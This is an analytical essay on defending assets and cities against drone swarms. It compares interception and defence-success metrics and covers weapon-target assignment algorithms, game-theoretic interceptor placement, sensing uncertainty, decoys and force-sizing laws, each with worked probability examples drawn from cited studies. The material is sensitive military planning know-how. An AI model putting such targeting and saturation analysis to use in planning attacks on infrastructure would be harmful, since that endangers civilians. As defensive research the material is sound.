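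A defence success rate is hard to test. According to DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*, a Pentagon test office report on the 2022 fiscal year, live trials against missile surrogates are too expensive and risky to cover every situation, so the Navy runs a limited number and uses them to check a simulation. An attack by ten drones also provides only one observation of the defence success rate, compared with ten of the interception rate. The defence would have to stop every drone in 59 consecutive attacks for testers to be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 95%.

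*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated swarm whose only goal is the survival of one asset. The defending drones carry weapons and the attackers try to avoid them, so the defenders can protect the asset by driving attackers away as well as by shooting them. Both methods are equally good if the asset survives, but a defence judged by its interception rate would get no credit for attackers it only drove away.

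They also vary the number of defenders against 50 attackers. As defenders are added, the predicted chance of losing the asset drops sharply around a threshold, from almost 100% to almost zero. An extra defender therefore helps very little when the force is far below the threshold, but a great deal when it is just short of it. The threshold is uncertain. In two versions of the model, it is 52 and 65 defenders when the attackers' weapons have 10% more range, and 37 and 30 when the defenders' weapons do.

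A simpler version gives 21 in both cases. In that version, defenders that have almost certainly been destroyed keep frightening attackers away, and the optimiser exploits this. Walton and colleagues call the effect "ghost herding". Choosing the right goal is not enough if the model lets the swarm reach it in an impossible way. Even real herding works only on attackers that can see the defenders.

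The defence success rate suits a warship, an ammunition store or a command post, at least during a short attack. It is much less useful when the attack is too large to stop completely, because the rate is then close to zero whatever the interceptors do. A planner relying on it would have no reason to prefer one drone getting through to nine. That difference matters even for a ship, if the ship could survive one hit but not nine.

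### A city hit night after night

Wilkening considers three possible goals for a missile defence. It could block an attack completely, reduce it by a certain percentage, or ensure that a certain fraction of the targets survives. He chooses complete blocking because the American debate at the time was mostly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Defenders against conventional attack drones have more choice, because a Shahed can wreck a transformer or part of an apartment block but can't destroy a city.

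The period counted also matters. In one of Wilkening's examples, a defence facing 200 missiles has to stop each one with a probability of more than 99.6% to have even a 50% chance that none lands on an allied city during an entire war. Similarly, if no drone reaches a city on 90% of nights, the city has only a 4% chance of going a month without one reaching it. Since some drones will hit the city, it is more useful to measure the damage they do than whether they arrive.

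Expected damage is the sum, over all targets, of each target's value multiplied by the chance that it is hit. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to decide where interceptors should wait. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a plan first and the attacker responds. The defender's plan is random, such as guarding one district on 70% of nights and another on 30%. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the interceptors are on a given night, and then picks the attack that is best for it.

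To set the values, the researchers asked seven security and defence officials to rate types of facility from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for national leadership buildings, security installations and power plants, 4 for hospitals, waterworks and densely populated areas, and 3 for sports arenas and tourist sites. In six real cities with these ratings, losses were about a third larger on average under a greedy plan, in which interceptors chase the closest attacker, than under the new method. The greedy plan did better in one city until the researchers reran their method with a finer approximation.

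With more interceptors, the attacker destroys a smaller share of the top-rated sites, but sites rated 4 benefit less. Mutzari and colleagues think this is because the attacker turns to those sites once the top-rated ones become too risky. Putting every interceptor at the most valuable sites would make this worse.

Unlike Shaheds, their attack drones can each strike up to four times. The defender learns where a drone is only after its first strike, so much of an interceptor's benefit comes from preventing the second, third and fourth. Interceptors would not have this benefit against Shaheds, which destroy themselves on their first target.

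### A long campaign

A defender may also want a high interception rate to wear the attacker down. Interceptions deplete the attacker's stock of drones faster only when those drones would otherwise fly home, as reconnaissance drones and reusable bombers do. A one-way attack drone is lost whether it hits its target or an interceptor destroys it.

For one-way drones, the interception rate determines how many drones the attacker must launch for each hit. If every drone that gets through hits something, the average is 1/(1 − q), where q is the interception rate. Raising the rate from 80% to 90% doubles this number from five to ten, and raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it again. An attacker that builds and launches 1,000 drones a month would get 200 hits at an 80% interception rate, 100 at 90% and 50 at 95%. At some point the attacker may decide that the campaign is no longer worth the cost.

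This measure is more informative than the defence success rate when attacks are large. Against 100 attackers, a defence that stops 80% and one that stops 95% will both almost always let something through, but the first lets through 20 drones and the second five. Ukraine publishes daily totals of this kind, which compare the number of drones launched with the number stopped.

However, the interception rate is easy to inflate. A decoy counts as much as a real attack drone unless somebody can tell them apart afterwards, and a drone heading for an empty field counts as much as one heading for a power station. A defence that went after the easiest targets first could report a high rate while letting through the drones that threatened important targets.

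### How the aim changes the tactics

Suppose a defender has three interceptors and faces two attackers, a jet drone and a propeller drone. Each interceptor has a 20% chance of stopping the jet drone and a 60% chance of stopping the propeller drone. The defender sends one interceptor after each attacker and has to decide where to send the third.

| Third interceptor goes to | Interception rate | Defence success rate |
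|---|---|---|
| Jet drone | 48% | 22% |
| Propeller drone | 52% | 17% |

Sending the third interceptor at the propeller drone stops more drones on average, because it raises the chance of stopping that drone by 24 percentage points, compared with 16 for the jet. Sending it at the jet gives a better chance of stopping both. That chance is the product of the two individual chances, and raising the chance of stopping the jet from 20% to 36% is a larger proportional increase than raising the chance of stopping the propeller drone from 60% to 84%. A defender trying to limit damage should send the third interceptor at the jet if a hit by the jet would do more than one and a half times as much damage as a hit by the propeller drone. The damage from each depends on its warhead and target.

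If the two attackers were equally hard to stop, the third interceptor could go to either one, but its launch time would still matter. Prengaman and colleagues work out an example in which two missiles approach a ship whose weapon succeeds 80% of the time. Three shots give a 90% chance of stopping both missiles if the ship can see the result of each shot before choosing the next target. Firing all three at once, two at one missile and one at the other, gives only a 77% chance. A defender that has to stop every attacker should therefore hold some interceptors in reserve, as long as there is time to use them.

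An interceptor whose only task is to guard the asset should also let a drone go once it has passed the asset and is flying towards another target, because chasing it would pull the interceptor out of position for the next attacker. The chase may well be worthwhile if the aim is to raise the cost of the whole campaign or to protect the city that the drone is heading for.

How a defence handles decoys also depends on whether it must stop every attacker. In Wilkening's model, the defence sets a threshold for how closely an object must resemble a warhead before it counts as one. A low threshold means shooting at more decoys, while a high one lets some real warheads through unopposed. A ship that must avoid every hit should set the threshold low and accept that it will waste interceptors. A country that expects months of attacks and has too few interceptors may have to set it higher.

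The two aims probably conflict most when a defender has to save interceptors for the next wave. Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of success, and faces ten attackers tonight and ten more tomorrow, with no resupply in between. Sending two interceptors after each attacker tonight gives a 66% chance of stopping all ten, with 0.4 getting through on average, but leaves no interceptors for tomorrow, when all ten attackers get through. Sending one after each attacker on both nights lowers tonight's chance of stopping them all to 11%, but lets through an average of four drones over the two nights instead of 10.4.

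A ship that will be out of range by morning should use all 20 interceptors, while a city should normally split them. Software that allocates the interceptors has to account for this difference, and a policy trained by trial and error will learn whichever choice its designers reward.

### Weighing the damage

Minimising expected damage seems to avoid the choice between stopping most attackers and stopping all of them. If every leaker does the same damage, it is equivalent to maximising the interception rate. If the first leaker destroys everything of value, it is equivalent to maximising the defence success rate. Most real cases lie in between, and the method can handle those too. It can also value an unused interceptor by the damage that interceptor is likely to prevent later.

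This shows that the measures conflict because they rest on different assumptions about how damage grows with the number of drones that get through. A planner can state those assumptions openly, but someone still has to supply the numbers for the formula, and those are much harder to agree on than the formula itself.

The officials can easily rate a power plant above a sports arena on a scale from 1 to 5. But adding up the ratings treats losing three power plants as exactly as bad as losing five sports arenas, and the officials probably didn't mean that. Addition also ignores how targets depend on one another. Losing a second power plant may be far worse than losing the first, because the first loss used up the spare capacity.

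The defender also needs to know what the attacker values, since that determines where the attacker will strike. Mutzari and colleagues point out that one side may care most about infrastructure and the other about civilian lives. Their method seems to tolerate errors in the defender's estimates of these values. It kept its advantage over the greedy plan when the estimates were 10% off, and in a separate test the plan remained effective when the values were changed by up to 100%. These random errors are fairly mild, though, compared with misunderstanding the purpose of the attack, which would make the defender wrong about many targets in the same direction.

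Mutzari and colleagues note that city officials also have to be seen to spread defences fairly, even if some districts contain far more valuable targets. The plan with the lowest expected damage might leave several residential districts unprotected. Planners could add a penalty for leaving districts unprotected, but its size would be a political decision.

Average damage is also a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe. If each substation counts equally, losing one every night has the same expected damage as losing a hundred on one night in a hundred. Engineers can repair substations lost one at a time, but losing a hundred at once might leave a country without power for months. A planner can correct for this by giving very large losses extra weight. If the weight is high enough, avoiding the catastrophe outweighs everything else, and the defender must again try to stop every attacker that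 could cause it.

Combining the measures may be more workable. Walton and colleagues describe how a planner could fix the survival probability that an asset needs and then find the smallest force that provides it. A city could do this for the few sites it most needs to protect and use its remaining interceptors to limit expected damage everywhere else. Officials wouldn't have to set the value of a nuclear power station relative to a sports arena, but they would still have to decide which sites belong on the list, and each site they add would leave fewer interceptors for the rest of the city.

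## Assigning interceptors when sensing is uncertain

Once planners have settled how much each attacker matters, they still have to decide which interceptor goes after it. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and the mathematics is the same for missile batteries and quadcopters. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, minimise the expected value of the attackers that survive:

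Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the value of attacker j, such as the damage it would do, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i stops it. The product covers only the interceptors that go after attacker j, and each interceptor can go after only one attacker.

Because the miss probabilities multiply, each extra interceptor sent at the same attacker removes less expected damage than the one before. If each has an 80% chance of a hit, the first removes 80% of the attacker's expected damage, the second 16% and the third about 3%.

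Assigning interceptors is hard because the value of sending one after an attacker depends on which other interceptors are chasing the same attacker. In the matching problems of pursuit theory, each pair's value doesn't depend on the other pairs, so a computer can simply add the values up. The number of possible plans also grows quickly, from 243 for five interceptors against three attackers to ten billion for ten against ten and a 53-digit number for 40 against 20. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

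The problem is easy in the special case where all the interceptors are equally good against any given attacker. The planner can find the best possible plan by assigning them one at a time, each where it reduces the expected damage most.

### Exact and approximate solutions

In its original form, a problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes to solve, according to Pytlak and colleagues. Newer methods are much faster because they assign a group of interceptors to each attacker rather than assigning each interceptor separately. The expected damage from an attacker facing a particular group is a fixed number, which removes the awkward product from the problem. The planner then only has to choose one group per attacker without using any interceptor twice.

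Forty interceptors can form about a trillion groups, which is too many to consider them all. The computer starts with a short list of groups and finds the best plan that uses only those, allowing fractions of a group at first. It uses this solution to calculate a value for each interceptor, which measures how useful it would be elsewhere. The computer then looks for a new group that reduces the damage by more than the total value of its interceptors, adds it to the list and solves the problem again. When it can't find any more such groups, it removes the remaining fractions by trying the alternatives in turn.

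Pytlak and colleagues tested several versions of this on a desktop computer. The fastest, which Bertsimas and colleagues devised, took the following times.

| Weapons | Targets | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.01 seconds |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 seconds |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |

Computation is slowest when weapons outnumber targets, presumably because many more groups are then worth considering. But for a few dozen drones, computing time is hardly an obstacle. Supplying good values for V and p is much harder.

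Many researchers use approximate methods instead, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and alter good plans to produce better ones. These usually find a good plan but can't prove it is the best. Others have software learn which drones to intercept first, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), or ask a language model to assign the interceptors, as in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025).

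### The value of a second attempt

The formula above assumes that the defender commits every interceptor at once. Suppose three attackers face five interceptors, each with an 80% chance of a hit, and the defender must stop all three attackers.

| Plan | Chance of stopping all three |
|---|---|
| All at once, three at one attacker and one at each of the others | 63% |
| All at once, two each at two attackers and one at the third | 74% |
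| One at each attacker, then a check, then the other two at any survivors | 94% |

In the last plan, there is a 51% chance that the first three interceptors all hit. In another 38% of cases, one attacker survives, and the remaining two interceptors have a 96% chance of stopping it. Two attackers survive about 10% of the time, and the remaining interceptors, assigned one to each, have a 64% chance of stopping both. All three survive less than 1% of the time, and then too few interceptors remain to stop them all.

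Without a check, the defender would need eight interceptors for a 94% chance of success. With one check, five are enough, and the defender uses only four on average because half the time it doesn't need the second wave. Further checks wouldn't raise that chance, because any plan needs at least three hits from the five interceptors, and the probability of that is also 94%.

Time for a second attempt can be worth more than extra interceptors. Checking the results of the first attempt before making a second beats committing every interceptor at once, even if the defender sometimes mistakes a surviving attacker for a destroyed one and leaves it alone, as long as the check catches more than 56% of the misses.

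Fast attackers leave too little time to launch a second interceptor after the first misses. In the running example, a 75 m/s interceptor launched from the asset meets a 50 m/s attacker 6 km out. If it misses and the crew needs 30 seconds to notice and launch another, the second interceptor meets the attacker 2.7 km out. A 150 m/s jet meets the first interceptor 3.3 km out and, if that interceptor misses, hits the asset 22 seconds later, before the second has launched. A second attempt at the jet is possible only if another interceptor is already in the air.

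Pytlak and colleagues simulated the same idea on a larger scale, checking which attackers were left after each of three rounds. Before each round, their planner prepares a plan for all the remaining rounds but carries out only the next one, using about a third of the weapons. This avoids calculating the best response to every possible outcome in advance, which is impractical because 400 attackers can survive or not in 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

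With 400 weapons against 400 attackers, about 40 attackers survive with or without checking, but checking roughly halves their total value because later rounds go to the most important attackers still flying. With 40 weapons against 20 attackers, checking cuts the average number of survivors from 0.3 to zero. With 20 weapons against 80 attackers, checking makes no difference, because the defence has little reason to fire again at an attacker it missed when so many others are untouched.

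These figures are probably optimistic for drones because, in the simulation, every check is correct, no new attackers appear, and any attacker that survives one round is still within reach in the next.

### A discount for doubling up

Allen uses a simpler assignment rule for the coverage-aware tactics that did far better than nearest-attacker tactics in his simulation. The first interceptor assigned to an attacker earns one point, the second a tenth of a point, the third a hundredth, and so on. The planner subtracts up to a quarter of a point for the interceptor's distance from the attacker, measured as a fraction of the greatest distance between any interceptor and any attacker. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total.

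This rule is closely related to the weapon-target formula. In that formula, if every interceptor hits with probability p, each additional interceptor on the same attacker is worth 1 − p times as much as the one before. Allen's discount of 0.1 therefore corresponds to interceptors that hit 90% of the time.

With these numbers, covering every attacker always takes priority over distance. Moving an interceptor from an attacker that already has one to an attacker that has none gains 0.9 points and loses at most 0.25. Distance matters more for the spare interceptors. In the example with five interceptors and three attackers, the rule normally assigns two interceptors to each of two attackers and one to the third. It would send three after the same attacker only if the fifth interceptor would otherwise have to travel farther by more than 36% of the greatest distance on the map.

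Assignments under this rule are also quick to compute, because Allen turns the problem into ordinary matching. Each attacker gets slots worth 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, one for each available interceptor, and each interceptor goes in one slot. The early slots fill first because they are worth more.

The rule's simplicity has drawbacks. In Allen's experiments, all attackers count equally, whatever they are about to hit. The rule also uses distance rather than time, so it may assign an interceptor that can't reach an attacker before the attacker reaches its target. This probably did little harm in the simulation, where the interceptors are always faster and start near the assets, but it would matter against jets or with crews spread over a large area.

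In the game-theoretic tactics, this assignment is only a first guess. The planner uses it to compute a rough path for each aircraft, assuming that every interceptor turns toward its provisional target and every attacker flies straight. It then treats the attackers as a team trying to make interception as difficult as possible, and finds a steering plan for each side so that neither can do better by changing only its own plan. To keep the calculation manageable, it replaces the real equations with simpler ones that are accurate near the rough paths.

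The planner judges each interceptor by its position at the end of midcourse guidance. It gives every possible target a cost c, which is lower if the target is close and needs little turning to hit, and combines the costs into a "soft minimum":

−τ log Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the lowest-cost target dominates steering. Suppose τ is 1 and an interceptor has two possible targets, with costs of 5 and 6. The planner gives the first target 73% of the steering weight and the second 27%. If the first target turns away and its cost rises to 7, the weights reverse, and the interceptor steers more towards the second target without waiting for a new assignment.

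This soft minimum does not seem to penalise two interceptors for drifting toward the same attacker. The provisional assignment keeps them spread out, and the planner recalculates it at regular intervals and whenever a drone is lost. The method's good results therefore probably depend on both the soft minimum and the provisional assignment.

In the last moments, the interceptor switches to proportional navigation, a standard homing rule that turns it in proportion to how fast the line of sight to its target rotates. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance keeps shrinking, the two aircraft are on a collision course.

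### Assignment with unreliable sensors

Allen's planner always has the position of every drone. Pandey and Muniraj, two engineers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drop this assumption in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*. They simulate six interceptors defending a cylindrical zone against ten attackers. Six can stop ten because an interceptor survives each capture and can go on to another attacker.

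Their method repeats these steps at short, regular intervals:

1. The planner lists the attackers it has detected. Detection becomes less likely with distance and with a weaker signal.
2. It estimates which attackers are working together. Each position is uncertain, so the planner represents it as a cloud of possible positions and assumes a link between two attackers whose clouds overlap enough.
3. It scores how critical each attacker is. The score rises if the attacker will soon reach the zone, is close to it, has many links to others or is likely to break in over the next few intervals. The planner lowers the score if it is unsure of the attacker's position.
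4. It predicts the same score a short time ahead and blends the two.
5. It estimates how long each interceptor would need to catch each attacker, and penalises pairs in which the interceptor would arrive too late.
6. It matches interceptors to attackers, favouring short interception times and critical attackers. No attacker gets more than one interceptor.
7. It moves an interceptor to a new target only if the improvement is large enough, and then makes it wait before it can switch again.

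The full version of step 6 also penalises pairs whose flight paths might lead interceptors to collide. Solving it takes too long, so the simulations use ordinary matching and leave collision avoidance to the flight controls.

Interceptors stop 99.9% of attacking drones when sensing is perfect, but 85.6% when it is uncertain. In an attack by ten drones, this raises the average number that get through from 0.01 to 1.4. Both rates depend on interceptors with a top speed three and a half times that of the fastest attacker, whereas the Sting interceptor is less than twice as fast as an early Shahed attack drone.

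Pandey and Muniraj removed parts of the method one at a time under uncertain sensing to find out which ones matter. They ran each version 100 times, with slightly faster interceptors.

| Version | Runs in which no attacker got through |
|---|---|
| Full method | 23% |
| No forecast of break-ins | 23% |
| No score for links between attackers | 26% |
| No control of switching | 22% |
| Interception time only, no risk scores | 26% |
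| Greedy assignment instead of matching | 7% |

The 23% is close to the 21% calculated earlier for independent misses. With only 100 runs, each of the higher figures could be off by about eight percentage points, so the only clear difference is between greedy assignment and all the others. Most of the elaborate scoring made no measurable difference, and the version that considered only time ran about ten times faster.

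These results don't support Pandey and Muniraj's argument that forecasting and switching become more useful when sensors provide frequent and informative updates, though it may be true. They chose this test's settings so that the ranking of threats would affect the outcome, but it hardly did. In a separate test with a much stricter detection threshold, the full method did no worse, at 27%. The experiments therefore show that uncertain sensing weakens the defense, but not which part of the uncertainty is responsible.

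They also prove a limit on how long the defence should need to clear the sky. If A attackers face D interceptors and A is at least D, the expected number of intervals after the first detection is at most

(A − D)/(ΘD) + (1 + ln D)/Θ

where Θ is a lower limit on the share of possible engagements that go ahead multiplied by a lower limit on the chance that each succeeds. For ten attackers, six interceptors and a Θ of 0.5, the limit is about seven intervals. The first term, which covers the time until the attackers no longer outnumber the interceptors, contributes only 1.3 of them. Most of the time goes on the last few attackers, when some interceptors have nothing to do.

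This guarantees only that the defence will eventually catch every attacker, provided that Θ never falls below the assumed value. An attacker may still reach the protected zone before it is caught.

### Switching targets too often or too rarely

A planner that updates its radar picture every second could also reassign interceptors every second. Suppose two attackers are equally dangerous, one 3 km north of an interceptor and the other 3 km south. Small radar errors make first one and then the other look more urgent. If the interceptor turns around every ten seconds, it makes no progress toward either, while each attacker gets 500 metres closer to the asset between turns. Battery-powered interceptors can't sustain this for long.

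Never switching targets also causes problems. An interceptor may be chasing an attacker that another has just destroyed, or a drone that has turned away from the asset. A new attacker may also appear much closer to the asset. If every interceptor keeps its first assignment, the defence loses most of the benefit of checking results.

Pandey and Muniraj's threshold and waiting period are a reasonable compromise, but their test showed no measurable benefit from controlling switching, so it doesn't show how high the threshold should be. Allen's rule has no explicit penalty for switching, but it mildly favors keeping the current target, because an interceptor that has been closing on its target is usually nearer to that target than to the others.

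The right threshold for switching targets probably falls and then rises during a flight. Early on, an interceptor hasn't flown far enough to lose much by switching, but the radar picture is often poor and likely to change again. Halfway out, the picture is better and the interceptor can still reach other targets. In the last few seconds, when the target is in the camera's view, switching would usually waste the attempt.

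### Decoys

A decoy causes a different kind of sensing error. The defender may know exactly where a target is but not whether it is worth an interceptor. In the weapon-target formula, this uncertainty belongs in V. A target that would do 100 units of damage if real, but has only a 30% chance of being real, has an expected damage of 30.

Pytlak and colleagues describe threat assessment as a separate step before assignment, in which software estimates each aircraft's identity and likely target from features such as its type and path. Errors in that step carry over into the assignment, and a friendly aircraft mistaken for a hostile one could end up on the list of targets.

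Suppose the defender has one spare interceptor, which could be the second sent after a drone that is certainly real or the first sent after a drone that may be a decoy. If interceptors hit with probability p and both drones would do the same damage if real, it is better to target the suspected decoy whenever its chance of being real is more than 1 − p. The same threshold applies whether the defender wants to limit expected damage or stop every real attacker.

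If interceptors hit 80% of the time, the defender should send one after any drone with more than a 20% chance of being real before sending a second after a real attacker. A drone that is 75% likely to be a decoy meets this threshold. If interceptors hit only half the time, the threshold rises to 50%, and the defender should send a second interceptor after the real attacker first. Decoys draw more fire when interceptors are more accurate, because a second interceptor sent after a real attacker adds less.

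Decoys can greatly weaken a defence that has only just enough interceptors. With three perfect decoys added to the earlier example, five interceptors face six drones that all look alike. If the defender sends each interceptor after a different drone, it has a 50% chance of covering all three real attackers, and its chance of stopping all three falls from 74% to 26%.

A second wave helps less than before, because some of the first interceptors are wasted and the defender may send more after the surviving decoys. A camera on the interceptor helps more if it can recognise a decoy early enough for the interceptor to switch targets. Pandey and Muniraj's method allows such a switch, but its score includes no factor that indicates whether a drone is armed, so it would treat a decoy and an attack drone on the same course the same way.

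### With and without a central planner

All the methods so far rely on a central planner that can reach every interceptor. Pandey and Muniraj assume secure, reliable links, and Allen assumes unlimited bandwidth, but jamming could make either assumption false.

Without coordination, interceptors can choose the same attacker and leave others uncovered. If the five interceptors in the earlier example each choose one of the three attackers at random, the chance of stopping all three is 43%, compared with 74% for the best plan that commits them all at once. Choosing the nearest attacker can be even worse if the interceptors start close together.

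Interceptors don't necessarily need to talk to one another. If they all have the same information about the attackers and run the same software, each can work out the whole assignment and carry out its own part. Problems arise when their information differs. If one interceptor doesn't see the second of two attackers, two interceptors may go after the first, each following a plan that looks correct given its own data. Uncertain sensing therefore does more harm without a central planner, because it can also make the interceptors' plans conflict.

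*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that needs neither satellite navigation nor radio links between drones. Three small quadcopters circle a moving ground vehicle. Each drone measures the relative positions of the vehicle and the other two drones, and speeds up or slows down to keep the spacing even. The circle stretches ahead of the vehicle as the vehicle moves, so the drones don't fall behind.

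When an attacker comes within 3.5 metres of the vehicle, the defenders leave the vehicle and circle the attacker instead. If it then comes within one metre, they close in until they collide with the attacker. In the test, they stopped just short of contact to avoid damage. Losing a defender doesn't stop the others from circling, because the spacing rule uses only the nearest neighbours.

The defenders were real quadcopters, and they carried out the whole sequence while tracking the vehicle with a typical error of three to four centimetres. They were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a tracking system in the room supplied the relative positions, with artificial errors added. The setup also assumed an unobstructed view in every direction. The test is therefore good evidence for the coordination rules, but it shows very little about whether cameras or radars could supply the measurements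 outdoors.

The tactic would also be difficult to use against a Shahed. The defenders circled the attacker for about 40 seconds before closing in, and a Shahed flying at 50 m/s would cover 2 km in that time. With the settings used in the test, a defender circling it would need to reach about 105 m/s while moving in the same direction as the target, which is faster than a Sting can fly. Slow quadcopters near the front are more plausible targets.

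The most important limit is that there was only one attacker. All three defenders pursue it together, which leaves the vehicle without an escort, and they never have to decide who goes after whom. Silveria and colleagues leave attacks by several drones to future work. The defenders would then have to split up, and assigning them to different attackers is the hardest part to solve without communication.

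Mutzari and colleagues argue that a swarm whose members each act on local observations scales more easily than a centrally coordinated defence but is less effective. They don't test this directly, but the claim seems right for a large defence with working communication links. A central plan is of little use to interceptors that can't receive it. One way around this is to do most of the coordination beforehand by assigning each interceptor its own area.

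### Dividing interceptors across a city

Mutzari and colleagues defend a city in roughly this way in their Stackelberg, or leader-follower, security game. Assignment begins with choosing where the interceptors wait, before anyone knows which drones will come.

The defender randomizes its plan because the attacker could exploit any fixed one. Suppose one interceptor guards two districts, and an unblocked attack would do 6 units of damage in the first and 3 in the second. If the interceptor always guards the first, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 3. If the interceptor splits its time equally, the attacker hits the first and the expected loss is again 3. The defender does best by guarding the first district two-thirds of the time. The expected loss is then 2 whichever district the attacker chooses.

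A real city has far too many locations for this method. The study's 80 city maps have between about 2,200 and 277,000 points each, and drones can move between points during the attack. Finding the best plan is also NP-hard once the attacker has several drones.

The researchers therefore split up the problem. Their software first groups valuable sites close together into neighbourhoods. Ideally, these are far enough apart that an attack drone would use too much of its battery flying from one to another. For each neighbourhood, the software then solves a small game between one attacker and at most one interceptor, for a range of probabilities that the interceptor is there. Finally, it treats each neighbourhood as a single target and works out how often each should have an interceptor.

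If the neighbourhoods meet certain conditions, the resulting plan is provably close to the best one. For example, there must be enough neighbourhoods, and an interceptor's presence must make a large difference to what the attacker can achieve. Real cities don't always meet these conditions. When they don't, the software uses a rougher grouping without the guarantee.

During the attack, each interceptor defends only its own neighbourhood. If several attackers arrive there, it picks one at random and ignores the rest, and if its target leaves, it stops at the boundary. These rules need little communication and avoid most of the penalty for switching. They can also waste interceptors, since one may wait in a neighbourhood with no attackers while three drones attack the next one.

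The division into neighbourhoods works because the attack drones in this game have limited batteries and gain most by staying in one area. A Shahed that has already flown hundreds of kilometres can cross a city in a few minutes and attacks only once. Against Shaheds, the boundaries would probably have to follow the interceptors' range and the likely approach routes, and neighbouring interceptors would need a way to hand over targets.

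## How many interceptors are enough, and at what cost

The best-known equations for how force size decides a battle come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote about air warfare during the First World War. Suppose N attackers and D defenders fire at each other, each attacker destroying defenders at a rate α and each defender destroying attackers at a rate β. If everyone can aim at any enemy and switches target as soon as the last one falls, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing:

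dN/dt = −βD and dD/dt = −αN

It follows that βD² − αN² stays constant throughout the battle, which is Lanchester's square law. With equal weapons, a force of 50 beats a force of 40 and has 30 left, because 50² − 40² = 30². Doubling the size of a force helps as much as making each of its weapons four times as effective.

His linear law covers a series of one-on-one duels, or unaimed fire into an area, where a larger force also presents more targets. Here βD − αN stays constant, the force of 50 wins with only ten left, and doubling a force's size helps no more than doubling the effectiveness of its weapons.

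Neither law fits an interceptor that rams its target. Both assume that each unit keeps destroying enemies until an enemy destroys it, but a ramming interceptor gets one attempt and is usually lost even if nobody shoots at it. Both also assume that the fight continues until one side has no units left, but attack drones succeed by reaching their targets, which they may do while most of the interceptors are still on the ground.

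Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer, developed a model for ships that fire missiles in salvos. The number of hits is the number of accurate missiles fired minus the number the defenders can stop. Dividing the hits by the number needed to disable a ship gives the number of ships lost. Suppose 40 accurate missiles approach five ships that can each stop six. Ten get through, and if two hits disable a ship, all five are lost. If each ship can stop eight, no missiles get through and no ships are lost.

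Hughes's salvo model resembles a drone raid in that the attack arrives as a pulse and can saturate the defence. The limit on what a defence can stop may also depend little on its stock of interceptors. Radio congestion, for example, can keep interceptors on the ground however many a crew has. But the ships in Hughes's model shoot back at one another, and their defences are as strong against the second salvo as against the first, whereas interceptors used one night are not available the next. The model's simple subtraction also hides the role of chance. Sixty-three interceptors that each hit 80% of the time destroy about 50 attackers on average, so the model predicts that none will get through in a raid of 50. The real chance of stopping all 50 is about 62%, even if the defence has unlimited time to check each result and try again.

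Counting attempts directly works better for one-use interceptors. The table shows these counts for 50 attackers, assuming that each interceptor has an 80% chance of a hit and that misses are independent.

| Aim and method | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|
| Stop 40 attackers on average, with one attempt at each | 50 |
| 95% chance of stopping all 50, checking every result and trying again | 69 |
| 95% chance of stopping all 50, committing everything at once | 223 |

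The number of interceptors needed therefore depends on the goal and the time available. Checking results saves more than two-thirds of the interceptors in this example, compared with three-eighths in the earlier example with three attackers.

### A fitted law for armed swarms

Defending drones that carry weapons can fire repeatedly, so the number needed depends on other factors. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated battles between two swarms of armed drones to find out how many defenders are needed.

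The attackers fly towards a single asset, keep a certain spacing and steer away from any defender that comes within six arbitrary units. The defenders start at the asset, keep the same spacing and fly towards the centre of the attacking swarm without trying to avoid the attackers. Every drone fires only at the nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill in each short time step falls smoothly with distance. The computer uses random numbers to decide which drones are destroyed, then removes them.

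Clark and colleagues ran thousands of combinations of 30 to 400 defenders, 50 to 100 attackers, and various weapon ranges and rates of fire, averaging five random starting arrangements for each. They measured the share of attackers remaining at the end. This is more sensitive than recording whether the asset survives, because the asset is destroyed whenever all the defenders are, however many attackers are left.

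In every case this share drops from nearly one to zero as the number of defenders passes a critical level. The level differs between cases, but if the number of defenders D is divided by an "effective" number of attackers E, all the results fall on roughly the same curve:

share surviving = ½ × (1 − tanh(log(D/E)))

With a natural logarithm, this simplifies to 1/(1 + (D/E)²). Half the attackers survive when D equals E, and a fifth when D is twice E.

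Clark and colleagues put success at about twice E and count even one surviving attacker as a failure, but by their formula ten of 50 attackers would survive at that point. They add that the exact shape of the curve isn't important, and they describe the simulated results as reaching zero, which the formula never does. So the factor of two is best treated as a rule of thumb from the simulations.

The useful part is the formula for E:

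E ≈ r × N × (attacker fire rate / defender fire rate)^0.6

r ≈ 5 × exp(−1.8 × defender range / attacker range)

N is the actual number of attackers. The formula for r holds only if the defenders have at least about 60% of the attackers' range.

Numbers matter more than rate of fire here. Doubling the attackers doubles the number of defenders needed, but doubling the defenders' rate of fire cuts that number by only a third. Halving it would require them to fire about 3.2 times as fast. The number of defenders needed to break even varies with the ratio of the attackers' fire rate to the defenders', raised to the power 0.6. The exponent would be 0.5 under Lanchester's square law and 1 under his linear law. It makes sense that the result is closer to the square law, because these drones aim, fire repeatedly and switch targets.

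In the paper's example, a planner chooses between two types of defender against 50 attackers with a fire rate of 1 and a range of 6. Option A fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two-thirds of their range. Option B matches the attackers in both fire rate and range.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Range factor r | 1.51 | 0.83 |
| Fire-rate factor | 0.66 | 1 |
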